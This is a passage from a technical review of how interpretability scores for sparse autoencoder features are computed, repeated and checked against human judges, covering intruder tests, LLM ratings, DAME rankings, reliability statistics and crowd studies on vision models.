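The intruder needs marks because the judge could otherwise pick the only passage without any. But if the marks are placed at random, a judge could still find the intruder without understanding what the feature responds to. When a feature fires on runs of adjacent tokens, for example, the marks form a block in each of the four activating examples but are scattered in the intruder.

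The test also needs a capable judge. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27%, barely above chance, while stronger models' scores track human judges' scores fairly closely. Intruder detection removes the explainer as a possible cause of a low score, but a weak judge can still cause one.

### What a feature with two concepts scores

Intruder detection barely penalizes a feature that responds to two unrelated concepts equally often. The invented Tuesday-and-pickle feature has ten activating examples, five for each word. Suppose the judge looks for the passage that has no partner, meaning no other passage in the list about the same thing, and guesses if there are several. There are 210 ways to draw four examples from ten:

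| The four activating examples | Ways to draw them | Probability | Passages without a partner | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All about the same word | 10 | 0.048 | the intruder | 1 |
| Two about each word | 100 | 0.476 | the intruder | 1 |
| Three about one word, one about the other | 100 | 0.476 | the intruder and the lone example | 0.5 |

The expected accuracy is 0.048 + 0.476 + 0.5 × 0.476, or about 0.76. Paulo and Belrose sort features into five bands, from uninterpretable (up to 20%) to very highly interpretable (above 80%), so this feature would be in the second-highest band. Its score would also exceed the 64% that human judges averaged on real features. A real judge might do better than 76%, since the intruder's random marks will often fall on a word like "of", a less plausible trigger than "pickle".

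Accuracy drops faster with more concepts. If a feature responds to k equally common concepts and has a large supply of examples, the same reasoning gives:

accuracy = [1 + 5(k − 1) + 2(k − 1)(k − 2) + (k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)/5] / k³

| Number of concepts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 100% | 75% | 56% | 40% | 29% | 24% |

Two concepts give 75% here instead of 76% because the number of examples is no longer limited to ten. As k grows, nearly every example is about something different, so the judge must guess among five unrelated passages and its accuracy approaches 20%. Intruder detection is therefore good at identifying features that respond to many unrelated things but poor at identifying those that respond to only two.

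Showing the judge more examples would make this worse. With nine activating examples instead of four, either concept would rarely appear exactly once, and the two-concept feature would score 98%. With three, it would score 62.5%. A lopsided mixture is also harder to detect. If nine of the ten examples were about Tuesday and one about pickles, the pickle example would appear in 40% of rounds, and expected accuracy would be 80%.

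A feature could mix two concepts and still get a perfect score. Suppose the upper half of its activation range contains only " Tuesday" and the lower half only " pickle". Every round draws its four examples from a single tenth of the range, so the judge never sees both words together. Paulo and Belrose also tried a variant in which the intruder activates the same feature at a different strength, and that variant would expose the mixture.

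The scores of the other two invented features depend on what the judge counts as a partner. The weekday feature scores 100% if Monday and Tuesday count as partners. The "bank" feature scores 100% if the judge goes by the marked word, and 76% if it separates the river sense from the money sense.

It might help to record which passage the judge picks when it's wrong. For the Tuesday-and-pickle feature, every wrong pick would be the only Tuesday passage or the only pickle passage in that round. Careless mistakes would not show this pattern.

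### Direct ratings

A simpler method is to show a language model a feature's activating examples and ask how well they fit together. This takes one call per feature instead of 50 or 100. Liu and Deng checked their classifier this way, using only five tokens per feature. In other prompts from 2026, the model gets more context and has to make more detailed judgments.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, had GPT-4o rate features from several kinds of SAE, including a new one that learns from whichever layer matters most to the model's prediction of each token. GPT-4o reads the tokens that activate a feature most strongly, along with their activations and surrounding text. It writes a one-sentence description and assigns the feature to one of four types:

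- A: a single word or word family
- B: a concept expressed in different words
- C: a role in context, such as comparison or contrast
- D: punctuation, numbers, function words, fragments or noise

It then scores the feature from 1 to 5. A 5 means a clear pattern without exceptions, a 4 means a clear pattern with one or two exceptions, and a 3 means a clear pattern with quite a few exceptions. A 2 means a broad theme without much structure, and a 1 means no pattern.

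These scores measure only consistency, so a feature that always fires on commas can get a 5 as easily as one that responds to an idea. When Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 features, GPT-4o assigned 56 of them to types A and D. An average score doesn't show this, so it should come with a breakdown by type. The types are somewhat fuzzy, though. One feature classified as a concept expressed in different words responds to "impose", "imposed", "imposition" and "enforce", but all three examples printed for it contain "impose".

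The new SAE averaged 4.44, compared with 4.15 for an ordinary SAE with a fixed number of active features and 4.25 for the best competitor. Each average covers 100 features. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 0.14, so the lead over the best competitor is only suggestive at any one setting. The new SAE scored highest at every sparsity level tested, which is more convincing.

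These averages also cover only a selected group of features. Before sampling, Zeng and colleagues removed every feature that didn't exceed an activation of 15 or had fewer than four active contexts. This left 5,319 of the new SAE's 16,384 features and 2,916 of the ordinary one's. Zeng and colleagues call the remaining features "interpretable", although the filter depends only on how strongly and how often a feature fires.

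A single coherence score can't distinguish a feature for commas from a feature for an idea. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, therefore asked for two separate scores. They were studying crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that learn one set of features for several layers at once. GPT-4o-mini sees a feature's top tokens and up to two passages, then returns two numbers between 0 and 1:

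- The semantic score says how far the tokens share a meaning. US states and cities would score 1, and unrelated tokens 0.
- The surface score says how far they share a form, such as digits, closing braces or words ending in "-ing".

A feature counts as semantic if its semantic score is above 0.7 and its surface score below 0.3, and as surface-level if the reverse is true. For Gemma 2 2B, a standard crosscoder had 405 semantic and 6,624 surface-level features, while Demou and colleagues' improved design had 3,319 and 4,153. More than half of the 16,384 features in each case got neither label. These features may be incoherent, or they may have scored between the cutoffs or high on both measures.

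Demou and colleagues report that their design finds 3 to 13 times as many semantic features as the standard crosscoder, depending on the model. These ratios are uncertain because the standard crosscoder's counts are so small, with only 160 semantic features for GPT-2 Small. A judge that wrongly labeled 1% of all features as semantic would produce about that many. The increase to 3,319 in Gemma is much too large for such errors to explain. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that cheap judges aren't always reliable at deciding whether a feature is semantic, which often depends on whether words with the same grammatical role also share a meaning.

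Prompts can also define coherence differently. Meng and colleagues filter descriptions with a judge that compares what the marked tokens mean or do in context. By that standard, "bank" should get a low rating because its examples are split between rivers and money. Under Zeng and colleagues' rubric, it would be a type A feature with no exceptions and could get a 5. Meng and colleagues' judge is also given an existing description, so its ratings aren't independent of the explainer.

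Direct ratings can at least catch the Tuesday-and-pickle feature, since a judge that sees both words among the top examples can say that they have nothing in common. But unlike an intruder round, a rating has no correct answer or known chance level, so an average of 4.44 from one judge can't be compared with the same average from another. Having the judge also rate some sets of randomly chosen passages would at least show how low its ratings go.

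### Ranking examples by activation

Zhang and Wang have a language model rank examples by how strongly they activate the feature. Their test, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), still relies on a written description, so it belongs partly with the explanation scores. Every question includes texts on which the feature fires, which avoids the problem they raised about rare features. For each feature, the procedure is:

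1. An explainer reads the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly and writes one sentence of at most 15 words.
2. From the remaining texts, a program draws one with a high activation, one with a medium activation and one with a low or zero activation. It marks the most active token in each.
3. A judge reads the description and ranks the three texts by activation, without seeing the numbers.
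4. After 20 such questions, the feature's score is the share in which the judge got the whole order right.

A judge that guesses gets one question in six right, or 17%.

The test requires the description to predict how strongly a feature fires, but a monosemantic feature doesn't need to fire at different strengths. The invented weekday feature fires equally strongly on all its tokens. Even with a perfect description, the judge can only identify the text on which it doesn't fire and guess the order of the other two, so the feature scores 50%. The Tuesday-and-pickle feature also scores 50% with the description "Tuesday or pickle". If it fired more strongly on "Tuesday" than on "pickle", a description that mentioned the difference could raise its score well above the weekday feature's. Zhang and Wang say that the test doesn't determine how many concepts a feature represents.

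The "dominance" in the name refers to how they choose features. A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σ |fⱼ(x)|

A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation, so if three features fire with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang average this over many tokens, divide each SAE's features into four equal groups, and sample from each group. They argue that a simple average over all features is misleading because a few features account for so much of the activity. In the median SAE, which has thousands of features, the ten that fire most often contribute 7.8% of the activation on a token.

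Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% perfect rankings, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang conclude that dominant features are less monosemantic. The gap is small but statistically clear, and it appears in 65% of the SAEs. It stayed about the same size when they compared only features that fire similarly often, but varied much more when they changed the language models. On six SAEs, all four pairings of two explainers with two judges produced a gap, ranging from 3 to 19 percentage points.

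The evidence from larger models is mixed. Dominant features did worse in 75% of the SAEs tested for Gemma 2 9B. For three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they did worse in only 42% to 50% of the SAEs, no more than expected by chance.

It's also unclear whether the gap has to do with monosemanticity. In two SAEs, dominant features scored about 10 and 12 points lower on DAME, but the gap vanished when Zhang and Wang gave the same features a yes-or-no test with marked tokens. They present this as a sign that yes-or-no tests miss the problem. It could equally mean that descriptions of dominant features predict where they fire as accurately as other descriptions do, and only fail to predict how strongly. That would be a fault in the description or a property of the feature, but not necessarily polysemanticity.

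Synthetic data can help here because the right answers are known. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features, each with a rule for which texts activate it strongly, moderately or not at all, and compared a correct description of each with one that swapped the strong and moderate cases. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, a test that predicts activation on a numerical scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. The yes-or-no tests could hardly distinguish the two descriptions because both make the same predictions about whether the feature fires. The experiment shows that DAME detects errors about activation strength, but it does not test whether DAME detects mixed concepts.

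In a second set of experiments, Zhang and Wang tested the claim about dominant features without using a language model. They generated artificial activity from 128 known concepts, trained 105 SAEs on it, and measured how closely each feature's activation correlated with each concept. A monosemantic feature should correlate much more strongly with one concept than with any other. In 71 of the 105 SAEs, the gap between the strongest and second-strongest correlations was significantly smaller for dominant features.

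This supports their conclusion, but dominant features also correlated better with their single best concept than other features did (0.45 against 0.27). Both groups correlated more strongly with the best "either this concept or that one" combination (0.62 against 0.36). So dominant features may often join two concepts, as the Tuesday-and-pickle feature does, yet still be easier than other features to match to known concepts.

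Correlation also penalizes a feature that responds to only part of a concept, such as two days of the week, even if it never fires on anything else. Zhang and Wang therefore also measured how often a concept is present when the feature fires (r), corrected for how common the concept is overall (p):

containment = (r − p) / (1 − p)

If a concept is present in 10% of all examples and in 55% of those on which the feature fires, the containment is 0.5. A feature that never fires without the concept scores 1, and one that fires independently of it scores 0 on average. Across 210 SAEs, dominant features again did worse, by a small but highly consistent margin. Both groups scored low, though. The dominant features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, depending on the size of the SAE, and the others between 0.10 and 0.11. By this measure, hardly any of these SAEs' features came close to isolating a known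 concept, so the comparison is weak evidence about features that do.

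## Choosing the examples and testing whether the score repeats

Every score depends on a sample of texts. Researchers must choose a body of text (a corpus), the length of each passage, which activating examples to use and how many, and what to contrast them with. Some of these choices raise or lower all scores, while others barely change the average but affect which features score well.

### The corpus

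If we score the invented Tuesday-and-pickle feature on business news that never mentions pickles, it fires only on " Tuesday". Its token entropy is zero, the description "Tuesday" predicts every activation, and a judge easily finds the intruder. On recipes that never mention a day, it would look like an equally clean pickle feature. No score can reveal the feature's second meaning if the sample contains no examples of it.

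In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues report the same problem in BERT, an older language model from Google. A neuron could seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex. They attribute this to both the geometry of BERT's internal space and the text corpora, which cover only narrow slices of possible English. They found the same illusion with linear combinations of neurons, so it could affect SAE features too. They recommend testing on several datasets.

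In one of Van der Ben and colleagues' SAE examples, the explainer described a feature of the small model Pythia-160M as specific bacterial species on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and as computer viruses on source code from GitHub. The simulation scores were similar (0.87 and 0.79), and the feature arguably stands for infection in general. Another of their examples, a feature of Apertus-8B, is harder to reduce to one meaning. The explainer described it as headings and titles on the Pile, attributions of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly-language code on GitHub, with simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. So a feature can score consistently across corpora without having a consistent meaning. But the explainer also mentioned assembly language for two of the other three features the paper shows for GitHub, so it may have been describing the corpus rather than the features.

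The corpus also determines which features get a score. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, in stretches of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in each layer's 131,000-feature SAE never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never fired. The features that did fire had similar median detection scores, 0.74 on the web text and 0.76 on the Pile.

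### Text length

The amount of text given to the subject model matters, as does how much of that text is shown to the explainer and scorer. When Paulo and colleagues increased the subject model's context from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the share of features that never fired fell from 15% to 5%, apparently because some features need more preceding text to fire.

Excerpt length made little difference to the median fuzzing score, which stayed between 0.74 and 0.76 across three lengths. But the median could easily hide a minority of features that depend on something outside the excerpt.

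### Strong and weak activations

An explainer given only the strongest activating examples tends to write a narrow description. Paulo and colleagues show this with a feature that fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". Given the strongest examples, the explainer described only buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. This description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection when tested on texts from the whole activation range. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer included enthusiasts and the television heroine in its description, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

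The strongest examples can also produce the better description. Another feature's strongest examples are clearly about food, often leftovers, and a description based on them scored 0.89 on both tests. With examples from the whole range, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. Over several hundred features, however, the whole range did slightly better, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 when each part of the range supplied equal numbers of examples, compared with 0.73 for only the strongest. A pipeline that uses the strongest examples for both explaining and scoring would never reveal this difference.

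Weak activations are also harder to judge without a description. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder tests, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest tenth of activations than for the strongest. Human judges averaged 64% overall and 78% on the strongest examples. Accuracy was still well above chance on the weakest examples, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75% throughout the range.

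In their other version of the test, the intruder comes from a different tenth of the same feature's range. If a feature detects just one thing, its strength shouldn't matter, and the judge should do no better than guessing, which is right about 20% of the time. If strength reflects degree (how angry a text is, for example), distant tenths should be easy to tell apart, whether the intruder is strong or weak. Across 3,700 features, Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest examples 51% of the time, but found a strong intruder among weak examples only about 13% of the time, which is below the rate for guessing.

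Neither account predicts this asymmetry. It may be because weak examples vary more. A strong example placed among four weak ones may be the clearest instance of what they have in common, so the judge rejects one of the weak ones instead. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. A score based on the strongest examples therefore covers only part of what a feature does, probably the part that is easiest to interpret.

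### How many examples, and what to compare them with

Showing the explainer more examples helps up to a point. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median fuzzing score was 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.74 with 20, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60.

The number of texts used for scoring mainly affects how noisy the score is. Suppose a description is right about 76% of activating texts and 76% of non-activating ones. With ten texts of each kind, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is about 0.10, so the same feature could score 0.66 on one sample of texts and 0.86 on another. With a hundred of each, as Paulo and colleagues used, the standard error is 0.03.

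The choice of non-activating texts lowered the score of the description "days of the week" by 0.1 in the earlier detection example, but it can have a much larger effect. For example, a feature might fire on " bank" only in texts about money. Random texts rarely contain the word, so the description "the word bank" scores close to 1.0. If every non-activating text uses the word to mean a riverbank, the same description scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such near misses through features with similar directions, which also gives a harder test of coherence. Scores based on random texts aren't comparable with scores based on similar texts, even if both are called "detection".

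### Changing one choice at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues' comparison of two explainers was one part of a study of how four choices affect four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The researchers used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 features in most tests, and changed one thing at a time:

- the corpus (the Pile, Wikipedia, GitHub code, or a set of cleaned web pages called C4)
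- the random draw of activating texts (five draws of ten texts from a pool of the 100 strongest)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases)

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation (ICC), compares two variances:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

Here σ²(between) is the variance from stable differences between features, and σ²(within) is the variance of a single feature's score when the pipeline changes. If the standard deviation is 0.10 both between features and within each feature's scores, the ICC is 0.5. If the standard deviation within each feature's scores rises to 0.20, the ICC falls to 0.2. The researchers call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of 0.75 or higher good. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

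| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording the description does little harm, except to fuzzing. A new explainer does more. New texts are much worse, and every figure in the first two rows is poor. (A true share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate can be, when one feature's scores differ from each other as much as the scores of different features do.)

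Differences in the descriptions don't explain the poor results across draws. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and expressions. The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Getting the same description each time therefore doesn't show that the score is reliable.

The low ICCs for fuzzing may reflect this particular version of the test more than fuzzing in general. Average fuzzing scores in this study were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, while Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76. If nearly all features score close to 0.5, a second run has hardly any differences between them to reproduce.

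### Stable averages, unstable rankings

If four features score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one run and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the next, the average is 0.75 both times, but the ranking is reversed. With hundreds of features, independent errors mostly cancel out in the average. Van der Ben and colleagues found that Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora, although individual features' scores changed a lot.

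To measure this, they compared the ten highest-scoring features from different runs. Their measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, which they then divide by its value for random lists:

lift = J / (k / (2N − k))

Here k is the length of each list and N is the number of features. With 250 features, two random top tens would share 0.4 features on average, and a lift of 1 means the overlap is no larger than that. When only the random draw changed, the lift was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus for simulation, 2.1 and 1.0 for detection, and 6.2 and 4.5 for fuzzing. Even with fuzzing, only two or three of the ten features reappeared. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten features with the best detection scores stayed on the list. Anyone who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single small sample, to study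 or to intervene on, is therefore picking them largely by luck.

The researchers are more careful about interpreting disagreement between corpora. A feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on Wikipedia may really be specific to one kind of text, so the disagreement can be informative. They argue that this can't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. That is reasonable, but changing the corpus also means drawing new texts, and drawing new texts from the same corpus already lowers agreement a lot, so the C4 result may have little to do with the corpus.

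They also compared three SAE designs and estimated how much each of five sources contributes to the variation in scores. SAE design contributed between 0% and 3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it contributed 15%. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw contributed 50% and the corpus 38%. The percentages for the five sources add up to about 100 without including real differences between features, so they show only how large each source is relative to the others.

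Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that a single corpus and a single draw can't show that one SAE design is better than another. On Pythia, the standard SAE averaged 0.76 on simulation and the Matryoshka SAE 0.60, but the two were practically tied on fuzzing and purity. That disagreement between scores is a better reason for caution than noise in individual features, which mostly cancels out when averaged over an SAE. The simulation gap was 0.44 standard deviations, too large to be an accident of which features were sampled.

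The averages aren't always stable, either. These are the average simulation scores for the five random draws:

| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

With more than 150 features per model, independent errors would move these averages by only a few hundredths. They moved by about 0.6, and in almost exactly the same way for two unrelated models. Purity also moved in parallel across the two models. Something about each draw must have affected nearly all features alike. Perhaps the same random seed picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of texts, in the same order. A scorer that tends to give earlier texts higher numbers would then do better or worse on every feature at once, depending on that order.

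A shared shift like this lowers the ICC, because it counts as variation within each feature, but it can't reorder the features. Since the rankings changed as well, the scores must also contain a lot of noise specific to each feature. Still, the ICCs near zero for simulation and purity probably understate how well those scores would repeat in other pipelines.

### Does sample size explain the disagreement?

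Paulo and Belrose report much better agreement. They gave 56 features 100 intruder rounds each, and the scores from different strong language models mostly correlated at 0.85 to 0.90. Van der Ben and colleagues used only ten activating and ten non-activating texts for detection, so the small number of texts is an obvious possible reason for their lower agreement.

It can't be the whole explanation. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, used only 15 test texts per feature, yet its scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 when GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge. Changing the judge is a weaker test than changing the texts, because unrepresentative texts can skew both judges' scores in the same way and leave the correlation high. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, detection scores also repeated well when only the explainer or the wording changed. Correlation also stays the same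 when all the scores shift by the same amount, whereas the ICC falls.

But sample size surely matters. With ten texts of each kind and yes-or-no answers, one changed answer moves a detection score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features within a draw. A standard formula from the theory of testing predicts how reliability R changes if a test becomes n times as long:

new reliability = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

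With ten times as many texts, the ICC for detection across draws should rise from 0.18 to about 0.7 on Pythia and from 0.07 to about 0.4 on Apertus. For fuzzing, it should reach about 0.8 on Pythia and 0.7 on Apertus. These are rough estimates because the formula holds only if the extra texts are of the same kind and their errors are independent. The formula predicts no improvement for simulation and purity, whose estimated ICCs start at or below zero, but removing the shared shift might help them.

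Small samples could explain much of the instability in detection and fuzzing scores. Testing this would require redrawing a hundred texts of each kind several times and scoring the same features each time. Neither van der Ben and colleagues nor Paulo and Belrose report such an experiment.

### A repeat test

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend running a pipeline several times with different random draws, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. The following version needs only two runs and also helps locate the problem. Passing this test doesn't make a score valid, since the Tuesday-and-pickle feature could get the same inflated score every time.

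1. Pick about 200 features at random from those with enough activating texts, and note how many you had to leave out.
2. Split each feature's activating texts at random into two halves that both cover the whole activation range. Split the non-activating texts too. Use a different random seed for each feature.
3. Run the whole pipeline on each half, including a new description if the score needs one.
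4. Compare the two averages. If they differ by more than a few hundredths, look for something that affects all features at once, such as the order of the texts.
5. If the averages agree, compute the correlation between the two sets of scores, which will be close to the ICC. Also count how many features are in the top 20 both times. Chance alone would give two.
6. If the correlation is low, score both halves again with the first half's descriptions. If it rises a lot, the explainer was the main problem. If it doesn't, use more texts. To get from reliability R to a target T, you need T(1 − R) / (R(1 − T)) times as many, so going from 0.4 to 0.8 takes six times as many texts.
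7. Repeat the test with a second corpus. If scores agree less between the corpora than between two halves of the same corpus, read the descriptions to see whether the feature is specific to one kind of text or seems to mean something different in each.

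## Checking scores against human judgment

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, so the usual check is to have people judge some of the same features and see whether the score agrees with them. The result depends heavily on the task people are given. They might find the odd one out among five passages, choose the more uniform of two sets of images, or rate a written description, and a score can match their judgments on one of these tasks but not on another.

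### Text features and the intruder test

Paulo and Belrose did their own intruder test by hand. They judged 105 features from SAEs for four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. A judge did about 10 to 20 rounds for each feature, in random order so that they wouldn't learn a feature's pattern by seeing it many times in a row. Average accuracy was 64%. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

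They then computed automatic scores for the same features. The correlations below are the ones they reported. The 95% intervals are not in the paper, but they are easy to calculate.

| Automatic score | Correlation with human accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Example embeddings, fine-tuned model | 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.85 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
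| Detection | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.62 |
| Example embeddings, off-the-shelf model | 0.42 | 0.25 to 0.57 |

The calculation converts the correlation r into a quantity z whose error is roughly bell-shaped:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.78 and n = 105, z is 1.045 and its standard error is 0.099. The interval for z runs from 0.851 to 1.240, which converts back to correlations of 0.69 and 0.85.

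The top three scores can't be ranked on this evidence. The difference between 0.78 and 0.75 is only 0.8 standard errors in a test that allows for the errors the scores share because they cover the same features. Overlapping intervals alone wouldn't establish this, because they don't account for those shared errors. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 1,400 features. The gap between the language model's intruder detection and ordinary detection is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

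The two scores at the bottom of the table make little use of the marked tokens. Detection gives the scorer whole passages without marks, and the off-the-shelf embedding model apparently didn't represent what the marks meant. The human judges saw the marks, so the comparison partly measures whether a score uses the same information as the judges. People sorting unmarked passages might have agreed better with detection.

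### Which figure to quote

The text of the same paper gives a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between human accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, again on 105 features. A separate table, for 56 features, lists Pearson correlations with the human scores of 0.83 for Claude, 0.80 for Gemini Flash 2.0, 0.78 for QwQ 32B, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table with the 0.75 doesn't list the language model used, but 0.75 is close to the result for Llama 3.1 70B.

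If it was Llama 70B, that would also explain another inconsistency. Paulo and Belrose conclude that embeddings agree with people less well than language models do, but their table shows embeddings slightly ahead. Both could be true if the conclusion refers to Claude and the table to a weaker judge. Some discrepancies are simple mistakes. For example, the 56-feature table gives the correlation between Llama 70B and QwQ as 0.89 in one place and 0.80 in another. None of this changes the overall findings, but it's a good reason not to put much weight on differences in the second decimal place.

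### How good is 0.78?

The correlation is in one respect better than it looks, because the human scores are noisy. With 15 rounds and a true accuracy of 64%, a feature's measured accuracy has a standard error of 12 percentage points. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, which seems about right for the spread described above, then even a score that tracked true human accuracy perfectly would correlate with the measured values at only about 0.9.

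In other respects it's worse, because the 105 features range from hopeless to obvious, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. If both sets of scores were bell-shaped and we kept only the half of the features with the best embedding scores, the expected correlation would drop from 0.78 to 0.60. Even at 0.78, the score is good enough to compare large groups of features, but not to be confident that a particular one is interpretable. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, a feature with a predicted human accuracy of 64% could easily have a measured accuracy anywhere from 33% to 95%.

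Paulo and Belrose also compared two human judges on 40 features, with three to five rounds per feature. The judges' scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge and 0.69 with the other. The 0.87 is surprisingly high for so few rounds. If each judge had seen a different random set of four rounds per feature, noise alone should have limited the correlation to about 0.5, given the spread assumed above. Perhaps both judged the same rounds, or the 40 features were unusually clear-cut. If they judged the same rounds, the result shows that two people tend to pick the same passage, but not that four rounds are enough to score a feature.

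Correlation also ignores any constant difference between judges. When the researchers sorted features into five bands of accuracy, the human judge mostly placed them higher than the language model did. They find this encouraging because it suggests that language models aren't succeeding by finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. That conclusion seems right for the average feature.

The human judges were the paper's authors, who know a great deal about how SAE features behave, and the features came from one very small model. Nobody judged the Gemma 2 9B or Pythia transcoder features by hand, so for those the paper compares automatic scores only with each other. Scores from intruder detection by a language model correlated with scores from example embeddings at 0.84 for 50 Gemma features and at 0.67 for 230 Pythia features.

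This kind of agreement is also limited as evidence, because the person and the language model do the same task and any fault in it affects both scores. The invented Tuesday-and-pickle feature would get about 76% from either. Agreement on intruder detection shows that a language model can stand in for a person in that task, but not whether the task measures monosemanticity. The results for fuzzing and embeddings are more informative, because those methods work differently and still give similar results.

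### Crowds and image features

Much larger samples exist for images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports results from more than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They took the two-choice test described earlier, picking the new image that strongly activates a unit. After passing practice trials, each person did 40 real trials mixed with five obvious ones to check attention. They got no advice on what to look for, to avoid biasing them towards colours or shapes. About 30 people judged each unit, and accuracy averaged around 80% when the examples were real photographs.

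Klindt and colleagues tested whether a program using LPIPS, a measure of image similarity, picks the same image as the participants. Agreement reached an AUROC of 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Agreement was weaker in later layers, probably because units there respond to whole objects, while LPIPS is mostly sensitive to local visual structure.

A newer similarity measure did much better. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, based their Machine Interpretability Score on DreamSim, a measure that its developers had fine-tuned on people's judgments of which images look alike. Across the units in the crowd data, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. The researchers estimate that with only 30 answers per unit, noise would hold even a perfect score to 0.82. For whole models, averaged over units,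 the correlation was 0.98. (The 0.71 and the 0.80 aren't directly comparable, since the first is about single choices and the second about averages over many people.)

They then used the score to make predictions about units that nobody had judged yet, which is the best validation of any score covered here. In each of two models, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation was 0.85. Choosing extreme units inflates the correlation but doesn't explain the order of the three groups, and a prediction made in advance is less likely to be right by chance than a fit to old data.

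Comparing the score with human judgment validates it only as a substitute for people in the two-choice test. That test is lenient towards units that respond to two unrelated things, so both people and the program would miss this problem.

### Choosing the more uniform set of images

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* compared its MonoSemanticity score with human judgment using a more direct question. Participants saw two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activate one feature or neuron, and answered "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The 71 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, earned two cents per answer. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and the majority vote decided the result.

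The majority chose the set with the higher score in 79.0% of cases, according to the main text. Agreement rose from 55.7% for pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% for pairs that differed by more than 0.8. The appendix has slightly different figures:

| Difference between the scores | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% |
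| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% |

The figure is 100% in the last row but 93.5% in the text, though the trend is clear either way. For the 1,000 pairs together, it is about 81%.

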